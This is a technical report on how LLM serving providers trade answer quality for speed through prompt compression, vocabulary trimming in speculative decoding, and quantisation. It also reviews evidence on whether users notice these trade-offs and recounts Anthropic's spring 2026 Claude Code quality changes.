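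In simulations of high load, Aggron completed 44% more work than a server without compression and cut the latency of the slowest 1% of agent tasks by 33%. The gain depends on load and the kind of work. When Ravi and colleagues limited prose to a fixed 4,000 tokens in coding-heavy production traffic, average latency improved by a factor of 1.02 at low load and 1.33 near saturation.

Accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs, but the team measured it with fixed thresholds of about 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, not on a server under load. At the lower threshold, two of the three models made 1.3 to 1.7 times as many tool calls in the bug-fixing test because they rechecked their work after each summary. These extra calls can offset some of the load reduction from compression.

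### What providers document

Published settings for shortening prompts depend on length, not load. OpenRouter's option removes text until the prompt fits the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process. When the option is on, OpenRouter looks for models with a context window at least half as large as the request needs. So a request that needs 10,000 tokens, including 1,000 for the answer, could go to a model with a 5,000-token window and lose 5,000 of its 9,000 prompt tokens. When the option is off, a request that is too long fails with an error. The option is on by default for models with context windows of 8,192 tokens or less, so some developers may use it without choosing to.

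OpenAI's voice interface truncates conversations that exceed the model's input limit. Developers can set a lower limit to save money, or have the interface remove more text at once so that it invalidates the cache less often. LiteLLM, a program that companies place between their software and the model providers, starts compressing prompts at a token count that the developer sets, according to LiteLLM's *prompt compression*. It always keeps the system messages and the latest user message, and stores the removed text so that the model can request it.

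None of these settings refers to queues or busy hours. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026), a research agenda, still lists compression that reacts to queueing delay and a full KV cache as an open question. The nearest confirmed practice is at Bing, where HiLO has a ranking model evaluate fewer pages during an overload. There is no comparable evidence for a chatbot or a model API. A provider could shorten prompts under load without documenting it, but when an assistant loses the start of a long conversation, the more likely cause is a length limit, which would drop the same messages regardless of load.

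## Reducing the vocabulary at decoding: FR-Spec, VocabTrim and the lossy alternative

A provider can also save computation by scoring only part of the vocabulary when the model chooses its next token. Most research on this method applies it to the small draft model in speculative decoding, where it leaves the answers unchanged. Using it on the main model changes some answers and saves very little computation.

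### Why the LM head is expensive

The LM head scores each token in the vocabulary by multiplying the token's row of weights by the hidden state, a list of numbers that the model's other layers compute from the text so far. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. In Llama 3 8B, scoring the vocabulary takes about 525 million multiplications per generated token, one for each weight in the head, and nearly all of them are for tokens that are very unlikely to come next.

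Developers use large vocabularies, even though they require a larger LM head, because they encode text in fewer tokens. *The Vocabulary Tax* (Singkul, 2026) found that a Thai sentence took four times as many tokens as its English equivalent with Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary. With Llama 3's larger vocabulary, it takes twice as many. Fewer tokens mean fewer decode steps and a smaller KV cache. These savings justify a larger LM head in a model with billions of other weights, but in a draft model, which has few other weights, the head takes the most time to run.

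### How speculative decoding keeps the output the same

In speculative decoding, the target model checks all of the draft model's proposed tokens in a single pass, calculating its own probabilities for each position. When few requests share the GPU, this pass takes hardly longer than generating one token, because reading the weights takes most of the time in both cases.

Let p(x) be the target model's probability for token x and q(x) the draft model's. The server accepts a drafted token with probability p(x)/q(x), or always if p(x) ≥ q(x). If it rejects a token, it also discards the drafted tokens that follow and samples a replacement from the tokens for which p(x) > q(x), with probability proportional to p(x) − q(x).

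Suppose the text so far is "They flew to" and the draft model's vocabulary lacks "Oslo":

| Next word | Target's probability | Draft's probability | Drafted and accepted | Chosen as replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Paris | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| London | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The server accepts half of the drafts and replaces the other half with "Oslo". Each word then has exactly the probability the target model gave it. The same holds for any draft, because accepted drafts contribute the smaller of p(x) and q(x), and replacements make up the rest of p(x).

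A poor draft only lowers the acceptance rate, which Timor, Mamou and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding*, define as

α = sum over all tokens of min(p(x), q(x))

For a draft with a trimmed vocabulary, α can't exceed the total probability the target gives to the remaining tokens, as Plaksin, Krutikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *SlimSpec*. In the example, this limit is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

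A missing token also invalidates everything drafted after it. If a draft has three tokens and the server accepts each with a probability of 80%, provided that it accepted the ones before, a round produces on average

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ = 2.95 tokens

The 1 stands for the token the target model always adds itself. At 75%, the average falls to 2.73. A user whose answer contains a rare name still gets the name, but slightly later.

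GPU rounding still causes small differences in the text, but they don't seem to be a systematic loss. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the same prompts in batches of different sizes and always took the highest-scoring token. Even without speculative decoding, the average answer length ranged from 674 to 737 tokens. With it, answers were sometimes longer and sometimes shorter.

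### Trimming the draft by frequency

In EAGLE-2, a widely used method, the draft model is a single layer plus a copy of the target's LM head. Ben Shoham (2026), in *Balancing Coverage and Draft Latency in Vocabulary Trimming for Faster Speculative Decoding*, calculates that the head accounts for 64% of the computation in such a draft model for Llama 3 8B. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *FR-Spec*, timed EAGLE-2 on a GPU and found that the head took 49% of the drafting time, or 62% with softmax. This didn't show up in earlier tests because slow Python code took up so much of the time.

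FR-Spec shrinks the draft's head in a few steps, without retraining:

1. Count how often each token occurs in a billion tokens of ordinary text.
2. Keep the most frequent quarter of the vocabulary, about 32,000 tokens. These make up 95% of the text.
3. Copy their rows from the LM head into a smaller table.
4. Use this table, and softmax over its scores, whenever the draft model proposes a token.
5. Check the proposals with the target model and its full vocabulary.

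On one A800 GPU, Llama 3 8B generated 89 tokens per second without speculative decoding. With EAGLE-2 and draft vocabularies of different sizes, the averages over seven kinds of task were:

| Draft vocabulary | Tokens per round | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 (full) | 3.89 | 181 |
| 64,000 | 3.80 | 197 |
| 32,000 | 3.63 | 202 |
| 16,000 | 3.40 | 197 |
| 8,000 | 3.13 | 186 |

Generation was fastest with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 12% faster than with the full vocabulary. With smaller vocabularies, the server rejected so many drafts that generation slowed down again.

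The results also depend on which text the token counts come from. With a list of 32,000 tokens chosen from general web text, the number of tokens generated per round fell by 16% on programming tasks. A list of the same size based on chatbot conversations reduced that loss to 8%, but did worse than the web-text list on translation and summaries.

VocabTrim (Goel, Agrawal and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2025) counts tokens in text that the target model generated. For Llama 3.2 3B, it cut the draft model's output head from 394 million weights to 101 million, and tokens per round fell by only 2% to 5%. The reported 16% speed-up is theoretical, calculated from tokens per round and the relative sizes of the draft and target models, not from measured latency. The same calculation gives 8% to 12% for Llama 3.1 8B.

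Whether trimming pays depends on how much of a whole round the draft's head takes up. Plaksin and colleagues, who work at the cloud company Nebius, derive the condition

share of tokens per round kept > (1 + νκ) / (1 + κ)

where κ is the time spent on the full head divided by the time for everything else in the round, and ν is the share of the head's time that remains after trimming. If κ is 0.25 and trimming cuts the head's time to a quarter, the draft has to keep 85% of its tokens per round. With a much larger target model, κ might be 0.05, and the threshold rises to 96%. FR-Spec's 32,000-token list kept 93%, so it would speed up the first system and slow down the second.

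### Choosing the vocabulary by context, or keeping all of it

For any particular sentence, a fixed list of 32,000 tokens contains thousands that are useless and lacks some that are necessary. Methods from 2026 choose a much smaller list at each step.

*Speculative Decoding with a Speculative Vocabulary* (Williams, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpecVocab, which compresses the hidden state to give every token a rough score. The LM head then calculates exact scores for only the best 2,048. Compared with EAGLE-3, the successor to EAGLE-2, SpecVocab raised throughput by 4.3% with Qwen3 8B and by up to 8.1% with other models. The gains are small partly because EAGLE-3 already uses a draft vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. In the same test, replacing that vocabulary with FR-Spec's made EAGLE-3 about 2% slower, and using VocabTrim's made it 1% faster.

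*NanoSpec* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) needs no training and builds the list from tokens in the prompt, tokens in recent drafts, and tokens the target model has recently scored highly. If "hull" has appeared in a text about an old ship, it is likely to appear again, however rare the word is elsewhere. The list stays below 3,000 tokens, and the GPU gathers the rows for these tokens while the rest of the draft model is running. With Llama 3.1 8B and EAGLE-3, speed rose from 362 to 430 tokens per second, and the number of tokens per round stayed at 4.25.

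SlimSpec shortens the rows instead of removing tokens, so the draft model can still propose any token. It can compress the hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 512 and calculate all 128,256 scores from those. This takes about 68 million weights, an eighth of the number in the full head, but makes the scores less precise. In tests with three target models, SlimSpec made the head four to five times faster and beat the other methods' overall speed-ups by up to 8% or 9%.

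A fixed draft vocabulary can give some users slower answers than others, even when the text stays the same. *SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi et al., 2026) found that in multilingual tasks, a typical trimmed draft vocabulary lacked about 22% of the target model's tokens. Trimming hardly affected acceptance for maths and code but clearly lowered it for other languages, summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. With Llama 3.3 70B, EAGLE-3 produced 3.00 tokens per round for code but only 1.71 for multilingual tasks. A separate draft model with the full vocabulary produced 2.59 on the multilingual tasks, but it was also trained differently, so the vocabulary may explain only part of the gap.

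### Little help during an overload

Checking drafted tokens adds almost no time while the GPU has computing power to spare. During an overload it has much less, and once it runs out, the work spent on rejected tokens delays other requests. With three drafted tokens per round, the target model processes four positions for each request. In the SPEED-Bench tests with Llama 3.3 70B and EAGLE-3, this yielded an average of 2.44 tokens, so about 39% of the work was wasted.

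On vLLM, Liu and colleagues found that the speed-up from an early version of EAGLE fell from 1.73 to 1.21 times on school maths problems as the batch grew from 1 to 128 requests. In *AgentSpec* (2026), EAGLE-3 made a coding agent based on Qwen3 8B more than 2.5 times as fast when the maximum batch size was one, but slower than with ordinary decoding when the maximum was above 32. Wen and colleagues report in *JS²* that at high enough load, drafting even one token per round slows the server. The RTX 4090 reached this point at smaller batch sizes than the A100.

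The break-even point varies a lot. At a batch size of 32, EAGLE-3 still made Llama 3.3 70B 1.9 times as fast on a newer B200 GPU. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their weights for each token, can also benefit from speculative decoding at larger batch sizes, because they run out of computing power later. An operator can't simply keep the batch small, because the request rate and the scheduler determine its size in a real service, as *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (2026) notes.

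A faster draft model doesn't solve this problem. Liu and colleagues found that checking the drafts takes most of the time and drafting only a small part, so trimming the draft model's head saves little. (Drafting takes a larger share of the time when the target model is small. One step of a separate draft model took an estimated 37.5% as long as a step of the 8-billion-parameter target, and 12.5% as long as a step of a 70-billion-parameter target.) A server that adapts to load would therefore shorten its drafts or stop drafting. Trimming the draft model's vocabulary is a way to speed up a service that still has spare capacity.

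### Trimming the target model's own vocabulary

If a provider trimmed the target model's head instead, the saving would not depend on spare computing power, but it would be small. For a 75% cut, the figures are:

| Model | LM head's share | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Draft model for Llama 3 8B | 64% of the computation | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% of the weights | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.5% of the weights | 1% |

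The saving is even smaller on a saturated GPU. At every step, the A100 that Nie and colleagues tested has to read 16 GB of weights and, when the cache is full, about 17 GB of cache. Trimming the vocabulary removes 0.8 GB of this, about 2.4%, while quantising all the weights to 4 bits would remove about 12 GB.

*The Ups and Downs of Large Language Model Inference with Vocabulary Trimming* (Bogoychev, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of trimming on BLOOM, a family of multilingual models with a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. On CPUs, generation took around 20% less time with the small models and 5% to 10% less with the largest tested, a 7-billion-parameter model. On a GPU, trimming did not speed up generation, even when the vocabulary contained only the tokens used in the answers.

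Reducing the target model's vocabulary affects output quality, not just speed, because no other model corrects the omission. Ben Shoham's list of 13,264 tokens covered 98.6% of the tokens that Llama 3.1 8B produced for competition maths but only 93.2% for general conversation. The missing tokens included "Britain", "Socrates", "seismic" and the programming term "enumerate". These gaps hardly matter in a draft model, and throughput still rose by 2% to 7%. A target model restricted to the same list would have to replace or respell about one token in 15 in general conversation.

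A model can still write "Socrates" after losing the token for it if the list contains every single character, because it can spell the word from shorter pieces. A list based only on frequency doesn't guarantee this. Spelling also takes more steps, and the model has had less training with those pieces. Singkul tested the effect on six models with up to 3 billion parameters, trimming the tokens they read as well as those they wrote. Bits per character, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by about 2.5% for each 1% of tokens that the model had to split differently. The method selected tokens from a sample of the user's own text. When the sample was large enough, it removed a median of 90% of the models' vocabulary rows, and bits per character rose by at most 2%. With only 4,000 lines of English web text, the increase reached 23%.

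### Other languages, links and idioms

The vocabulary can also be trimmed by script, for example by keeping only Chinese characters for a Chinese conversation. Bogoychev and colleagues tried this with 50 questions in each of four languages. Between 16 and 22 of the Chinese answers changed, depending on the size of the BLOOM model, compared with at most one of the English answers. A changed answer isn't necessarily worse, but Chinese text often contains Latin letters, and the model can't write a web address without them. Strict filtering by script also removes emojis and rules out text that mixes languages.

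Keeping the Latin alphabet solves much of this. Singkul found that a list with only Thai script lost 3.5% to 6.6% of the tokens in Thai text for most vocabularies, and that adding Latin script eliminated the loss. During an overload, though, one batch may contain requests in a dozen languages. A shared list would have to cover all of them, which leaves less to trim.

Only the research on machine translation used human evaluation. *The Devil is in the Details* (Domhan, Hasler and colleagues, 2022) describes vocabulary selection as very common in practice for translation systems. The standard method looks up each word of the source sentence in a table of likely translations and lets the model use only those. With 200 candidates per word, latency for the slowest tenth of sentences fell by about half on CPUs and by 21% to 23% on GPUs. A chatbot would gain much less, because the translation models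 had only two layers in the part that generates the output.

BLEU, an automatic score based on matching words, fell by at most 0.3 points, but professional translators noticed a bigger difference. They rated sentences that two selection methods had translated differently, and scored the standard method 1% to 6% below the model with its full vocabulary. Idioms were affected most, since their translations rarely follow from the individual words. A German translator might render "cool as a cucumber" as "die Ruhe selbst" (calm itself), and a list built word by word is unlikely to contain all the tokens for that phrase. For English idioms translated into Russian, the lists contained only 66% of the required tokens, compared with 93% for whole sentences.

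The Amazon team then trained the model to predict the list from the whole sentence. Ratings returned to the level of the full vocabulary, and the system stayed about as fast. Trimming the target's vocabulary therefore doesn't have to make answers noticeably worse, but when it does, the usual automatic scores may not show it.

### What providers are known to use

Draft models with trimmed vocabularies are in use. EAGLE-3 has one built in, and *MiniCPM4* (2025), a family of models for phones and laptops, uses FR-Spec, with the target model still checking the draft's tokens. The closest documented practice to trimming the target's own vocabulary is in translation, where the restriction is fixed rather than triggered by load.

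None of these studies describes a chatbot or model API that trims the target model's vocabulary when load rises, and a provider would have little reason to do so because it saves so little. In 2025, a bug in the token selection step sometimes excluded Claude's most probable next token, but this was not an attempt to save computation.

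## Whether people can tell quantised answers from full-precision ones

Quantisation saves far more memory and time than trimming the vocabulary, so providers have much more reason to use it. At 8 bits, benchmark scores hardly change and voters in blind comparisons show no clear preference. At 4 bits, average scores also stay close to those at full precision, but people who see both answers side by side choose the full-precision one slightly more often. Ordinary users see only one answer to each question and have to judge the service from that.

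### Losses by task

Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Meta's Llama 3.1 models in three quantised formats. Two of the formats store both weights and activations in 8 bits, either as floating-point numbers or as integers. The third stores the weights as 4-bit integers and keeps the activations at 16 bits. The model with 70 billion parameters got these scores (higher is better):

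| Task | 16 bits | 8-bit floating point | 8-bit integers | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 57.0 | 57.7 | 57.0 | 56.3 |
| Code | 79.7 | 80.0 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| Long context | 83.3 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| School maths | 94.9 | 94.5 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| Competition maths | 26.1 | 28.0 | 23.9 | 24.4 |

The chat score comes from a language model that judged answers to 500 complex prompts, so it isn't a human rating.

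Scores on competition maths showed the largest relative changes. They fell by 8% with 8-bit integers and by 7% with 4-bit weights, but rose by 7% with 8-bit floating point. Rounding the weights is very unlikely to have improved the model's maths, so chance can probably produce differences of this size. The loss with 4-bit weights is more credible because it appeared at all three model sizes. The score fell from 15.7 to 14.8 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 38.9 to 37.6 in the 405-billion-parameter model.

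Small models generally lose more quality when quantised. With 4-bit weights, the 8-billion-parameter model's chat score fell from 25.8 to 24.0 and its long-context score from 82.8 to 81.1. It also often rearranged its sentences, though it preserved their meaning, while the larger models kept closely to the words and sentence structures of their 16-bit versions.

The loss depends on how a model is quantised as well as on the number of bits. An earlier study had reported a 10-point drop for the largest model with 8-bit integers on a set of hard tests. Kurtić and colleagues tuned the procedure more carefully and measured a drop of only 0.7 points. They also compared two common ways of producing 4-bit weights. The small model scored 67.1 on code with GPTQ and 63.0 with AWQ, compared with 67.3 at 16 bits. Two providers could therefore both offer a "4-bit" version of the same model and deliver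 code of noticeably different quality.

In the team's speed tests, 4-bit weights were the most efficient choice when the server handled requests one at a time, but the 8-bit formats gave the highest throughput with continuous batching. A provider whose GPUs have no spare computing power may therefore gain most from an 8-bit format, which reduces quality only slightly. 4-bit weights free more memory, which helps if the KV cache is the bottleneck.

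### Reasoning models and the limit at 4 bits

Small rounding errors can accumulate more over the long output of a reasoning model. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* on open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using mathematics, science and programming problems. They found no meaningful loss of accuracy with 8-bit weights and activations. With 4-bit weights, the loss was usually around one percentage point or less.

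Quality fell sharply below 4 bits. The smallest model averaged 48.7% over five tests at 16 bits, 47.4% at 4 bits with AWQ, and 38.1% at 3 bits with GPTQ, the better of the two methods at that precision. Accuracy fell most on hard problems. With AWQ, going from 4 bits to 3 cut accuracy from 83.5% to 65.8% on school maths and from 23.3% to 3.3% on competition maths.

Mild quantisation did not make the models reason for longer. Aggressive quantisation sometimes did, especially in small models, and the extra tokens would cancel part of the saving. Liu and colleagues also found that a large quantised model balanced accuracy and speed better than a smaller model at 16 bits. During an overload, this favours lowering the precision over switching to a smaller model.

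Most of the models in these tests had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's answers. QwQ, which had learned through reinforcement learning, was more sensitive to quantisation. Many of today's reasoning models also rely on reinforcement learning, so the average results may understate how much quantisation harms them.

### Other languages

English benchmarks can miss losses in other languages. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) tested models from Cohere, the company where they worked. With 4-bit weights, the 35-billion-parameter Command R lost 2.2% of its English score on school maths. It lost an average of 13.1% across five other languages, and 17.3% in Chinese.

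The pattern did not hold for the larger Command R+, with 103 billion parameters, which lost 4.4% in English and about 3% in the other languages. These figures are for the common method, which uses one scale factor per group of weights. With one scale factor per column, the model lost 8.8% in the other languages.

One possible cause is that quantisation programs often use English sample text to work out which weights matter most. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) tested this idea on Llama 3.3 70B, using sample texts in several languages. It reports that English samples did not hurt other languages disproportionately, and that samples in other languages brought no significant improvement. The test measured correct answers, so native speakers would still need to judge whether the model's Japanese sounds natural.

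### Same score, different answers

A model's score can stay about the same while many of its answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call it a flip when compression changes an answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They compared six quantisation schemes with the 16-bit models on seven tests. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Only one scheme, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, caused almost no flips.

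Quantisation corrects many answers, despite adding errors to the weights, because models change their wrong answers more readily than their right ones. This happens even though a changed wrong answer to a four-option question has only one chance in three of becoming right, while a changed right answer always becomes wrong. Dutta and colleagues measured the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the gap averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Quantisation shifts all these probabilities slightly, which is more likely to reverse a narrow lead than a wide one.

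One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of that model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. If the model had originally answered 650 of 1,000 questions correctly, about 32 right answers would become wrong. About 46 wrong answers would change, and if half of those changed to the correct option, 23 would become right. Accuracy would fall only from 65.0% to 64.1%, although 55 answers would have switched between right and wrong. The 23 new right answers would not help users who had relied on the 32 that became wrong.

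The number of flips depends on the task. An 8-bit and a 4-bit version made with the same tool flipped 12% to 30% of answers to school maths problems, but only 2% to 4% of answers to trivia questions. Removing the last layers of Llama 2 13B hardly affected accuracy at first but caused steadily more flips. Microsoft has validated a similar layer reduction for Bing.

Some answers change between runs even without compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a small decision-making model, estimates this background rate by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and input orders. A flip rate reported without this baseline may overstate the effect of quantisation.

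Perplexity, one of the measures in the MorphServe tests, can also hide changes because it depends on the average log-probability of the words in a text. If quantisation raises the log-probability of half the words and lowers that of the other half by the same amount, perplexity stays the same.

To find out whether flips matter in conversation, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers to 80 two-part questions out of ten. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 at 16 bits, 7.06 in an 8-bit version and 7.02 in a 4-bit version. But the 4-bit version of the 13-billion-parameter model scored 6.81, higher than the original's 6.52. The team attributes such gains to noise in GPT-4's scoring. If noise can add 0.3 points, the 70B model's loss of 0.4 is not strong evidence that quantisation made its answers worse.

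The team also read the answers of the 70-billion-parameter model. In one test, the user asked for a list of only books published after 1980. The 4-bit model included one from 1954 and left out one from 1997. The team found similar problems in about 30 questions, though it calls its reading subjective.

### Blind votes on Llama 3.1 405B

People who know which version they are using may see the differences they expect. In *Llama 3.1 405B*, a blog post about hosting Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, Durner wrote that answers from Amazon's and NVIDIA's services appeared better than those from a quantised version hosted elsewhere. But Durner knew which service had produced each answer, and suspected that the other host had changed more than the precision.

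Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, removes this knowledge. As Willison (2025) explains, visitors send a prompt to two randomly selected anonymous models and choose the better answer. The site turns the votes into Elo scores, as in chess. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, its expected win rate is

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The site has ranked a 16-bit and an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B separately:

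| Votes | 16-bit version | 8-bit version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts, October 2025 | 1337 ± 6 | 1332 ± 6 | 5 |
| All prompts, December 2025 | 1335 ± 4 | 1333 ± 3 | 2 |

The October scores on LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) come from 10,702 votes for the 16-bit version and 16,287 for the 8-bit version. The December scores come from 41,932 and 60,272 votes, respectively. A copy of the December leaderboard lacks model names, but the licences, scores and vote counts make it almost certain that these two entries are the same two versions.

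If the errors in the two December scores are independent, the true gap lies roughly between −3 and 7 points. Even at 7 points, voters would prefer the 16-bit version only 51 times out of 100. The ranking had hardly changed by November 2026, when Arena (2026) placed the 16-bit version 252nd and the 8-bit version 255th among 427 models.

This is strong evidence that most people can't tell a good 8-bit version of a very large model from the original. It doesn't cover 4-bit versions or small models, which usually lose more quality.

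### Native speakers compare 4-bit answers

Marchisio and colleagues gathered human ratings of 4-bit answers in five languages. Native-level speakers saw a prompt with two answers in random order, one from the 16-bit Command R+ and the other from a quantised version, and said which they preferred. Each language had 150 difficult prompts and 150 easier ones. The table shows how often raters preferred the quantised version. If the two were equally good, the figure would be about 50%.

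| Language | 8-bit, difficult | 8-bit, easier | 4-bit, difficult | 4-bit, easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.0% | 47.0% | 46.3% | 45.0% |
| French | 46.3% | 50.3% | 41.7% | 45.3% |
| Spanish | 50.3% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 49.3% |
| Japanese | 53.7% | 56.0% | 42.0% | 51.3% |
| Korean | 44.0% | 50.0% | 47.7% | 46.0% |
| Average | 48.5% | 50.1% | 45.1% | 47.4% |

In the study's best-known result, human raters found a 16.0% drop in Japanese, while automatic tests found a drop of only 1.7%. The 16.0% comes from a win rate of 42.0%, which is 8 points, or 16.0%, below the expected 50%. The 1.7% is an average fall in test scores. The two percentages use different scales, so they don't mean that raters saw nine times as much damage.

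The Japanese result is also uncertain. With 150 comparisons, two equally good models would produce a result at least this far from 50% about one time in 20, and the table contains 20 separate results. Raters preferred the 8-bit version in 56% of the easier Japanese comparisons, although quantisation is unlikely to have improved the model's Japanese.

The average for 4-bit answers to difficult prompts is more convincing. Over 750 comparisons, raters preferred the 16-bit answer about 55% of the time, an Elo gap of 34 points. If the comparisons were independent, a result this far from 50% would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but the prompts were translations of the same 150 texts, so the true probability is somewhat higher. For the 8-bit version, the average over all 1,500 comparisons was 49.3%, too close to 50% to show a difference.

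Automatic judges were not a dependable substitute for the human raters. On the difficult Japanese prompts, the 4-bit version's win rate was 42.4% with GPT-4 as the judge, close to the human figure, but exactly 50% with a reward model, a program trained to predict human preferences.

### How many answers it takes to notice

The number of blind comparisons needed to detect a difference grows quickly as the difference shrinks. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number is

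n = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

where p is how often people prefer the better model.

| Elo gap | Better model preferred | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | 237,000 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 38,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 34 | 54.9% | 800 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |

These numbers are for direct comparisons between the two versions. Arena mostly compares each version with other models, so detecting a 10-point gap would take more votes, about 19,000 for each version.

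Chatbot users can't compare two versions blind, but they can count failures, such as code that doesn't run. If quantisation raises the failure rate from 10% to 13%, a user needs about 1,770 tasks before the change and 1,770 after to detect it. At 20 tasks a day, each period lasts three months. If the failure rate doubles to 20%, each period needs only about 200 tasks, or ten days.

Load-triggered quantisation is harder to detect because it affects only part of a user's work. Suppose a user runs a fifth of their tasks in busy hours, and 13% of those fail, compared with 10% of the rest. Even if they know which hours are busy, they need about 5,400 tasks to detect the difference. At 20 tasks a day, that takes nine months, and the provider will probably have replaced the model by then.

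Users can also mistake chance failures for a worse model. At a failure rate of 10%, a user who sends 20 tasks in a day has a 4.3% chance of at least five failures. Among 1,000 such users, about 43 would have a day like this even though nothing had changed. At a failure rate of 13%, about 108 would. Complaints could therefore more than double after a change that almost no individual user could prove. However, about 43 of those 108 users would probably have had a bad day anyway.

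A provider can tell quantised answers from full-precision ones much more easily than users can, provided that it measures failures and not just average ratings. It knows which version produced each answer and can compare thousands of tasks within minutes.

### Delay is easier to notice

Users can measure a delay without knowing what a better answer would have looked like. Suppose the first token normally takes one second, with a standard deviation of half a second. If an overload adds two seconds, timing a couple of requests in each of a quiet and a busy period is enough to detect it with the same 80% probability. If it adds only a fifth of a second, the user has to time about 100 requests in each period.

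A provider that wants to avoid complaints therefore has a reason to choose a small loss of quality over a long wait, but that doesn't mean users are better off. Marchisio and colleagues showed raters finished answers, so the raters' 55 to 45 preference for 16 bits doesn't account for waiting. A fair test of load shedding would give one group full-precision answers after a realistic queue and another group 4-bit answers immediately, then ask both how satisfied they were.

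## Claude Code in spring 2026: three changes that lowered quality

In March 2026, Anthropic accepted a small loss of quality in its coding agent, Claude Code, to avoid long waits, and many users told the company they would rather wait. Two later changes unintentionally made the agent worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, describes all three changes.

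| Change | In effect in 2026 | Intended benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits |
| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Faster return to old sessions |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Shorter output |

The changes were in the software around the model. Claude Code sends the model a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't normally see), the conversation so far and some settings. According to Anthropic, the changes didn't affect the serving layer or developers who called the models directly through the API. Two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, had the same problems as Claude Code.

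Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints showed no consistent pattern. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

### Less reasoning by default

A setting called effort controls how much reasoning Claude writes out before it answers or edits a file. More reasoning means a longer wait. At 50 tokens per second, 6,000 tokens of reasoning take two minutes and 3,000 take one.

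Less reasoning also frees space in the KV cache. Cutting the output from 4,000 tokens to 2,000 in a 50,000-token conversation reduces total cache use by 51%, according to Nie and colleagues' formula. The saving shrinks if the model then needs extra steps to fix its mistakes.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default effort in Claude Code to high. Some users found that the model used a lot of tokens and occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less latency on most tasks, and avoided the occasional very long waits. It also made users' allowances last longer. On 4 March, the company made medium the default.

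Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News (as bcherny) that a dialog box had announced the change and let people opt out. Claude Code also displayed the effort level the first few times people opened it. One user replied that they had learned of the new default only after the output "nosedived", and that repairing the damage had taken about a day.

Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and made the effort selector more visible, but most people stayed on medium. That is only weak evidence that they preferred medium, since many people never change a default. After more complaints, Anthropic made high effort the default again on 7 April. Opus 4.7, released nine days later, had an even higher default.

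Anthropic had detected this loss in its tests before users noticed it, but wrongly assumed that they would accept it in return for speed. A result for most tasks is also weak evidence about the hardest ones, where a long chain of reasoning probably helps most.

In the same report, Anthropic writes, "We never intentionally degrade our models." The company did not alter the model, but it deliberately lowered the default effort after its own tests had shown that lower effort gave slightly worse results. Programmers who kept the default therefore got a weaker assistant. The change was a disclosed trade of quality for lower latency, and it applied at all times, whatever the load.

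### Reasoning deleted on every turn

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for an edit remain available later. It also relies on prefix caching. In a 12 April reply to a complaint from cmaster11 (2026), *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage*, Cherny explained that the main agent's cache lasts one hour. Users who return after a longer break often have to wait while the server processes the whole conversation again.

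InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* recounts an extreme example of this from Cherny, in which a user with 900,000 tokens of context takes an hour's break and their next message uses up a significant share of their allowance, especially on the cheaper Pro plan.

On 26 March, Anthropic tried to reduce this computation by removing old reasoning when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. The server has already lost the cache by then, so removing the reasoning first shortens the prefill. For example, removing 50,000 tokens of old reasoning from a 200,000-token session cuts the prefill by a quarter. Claude Code was supposed to do this once and then keep all new reasoning as usual.

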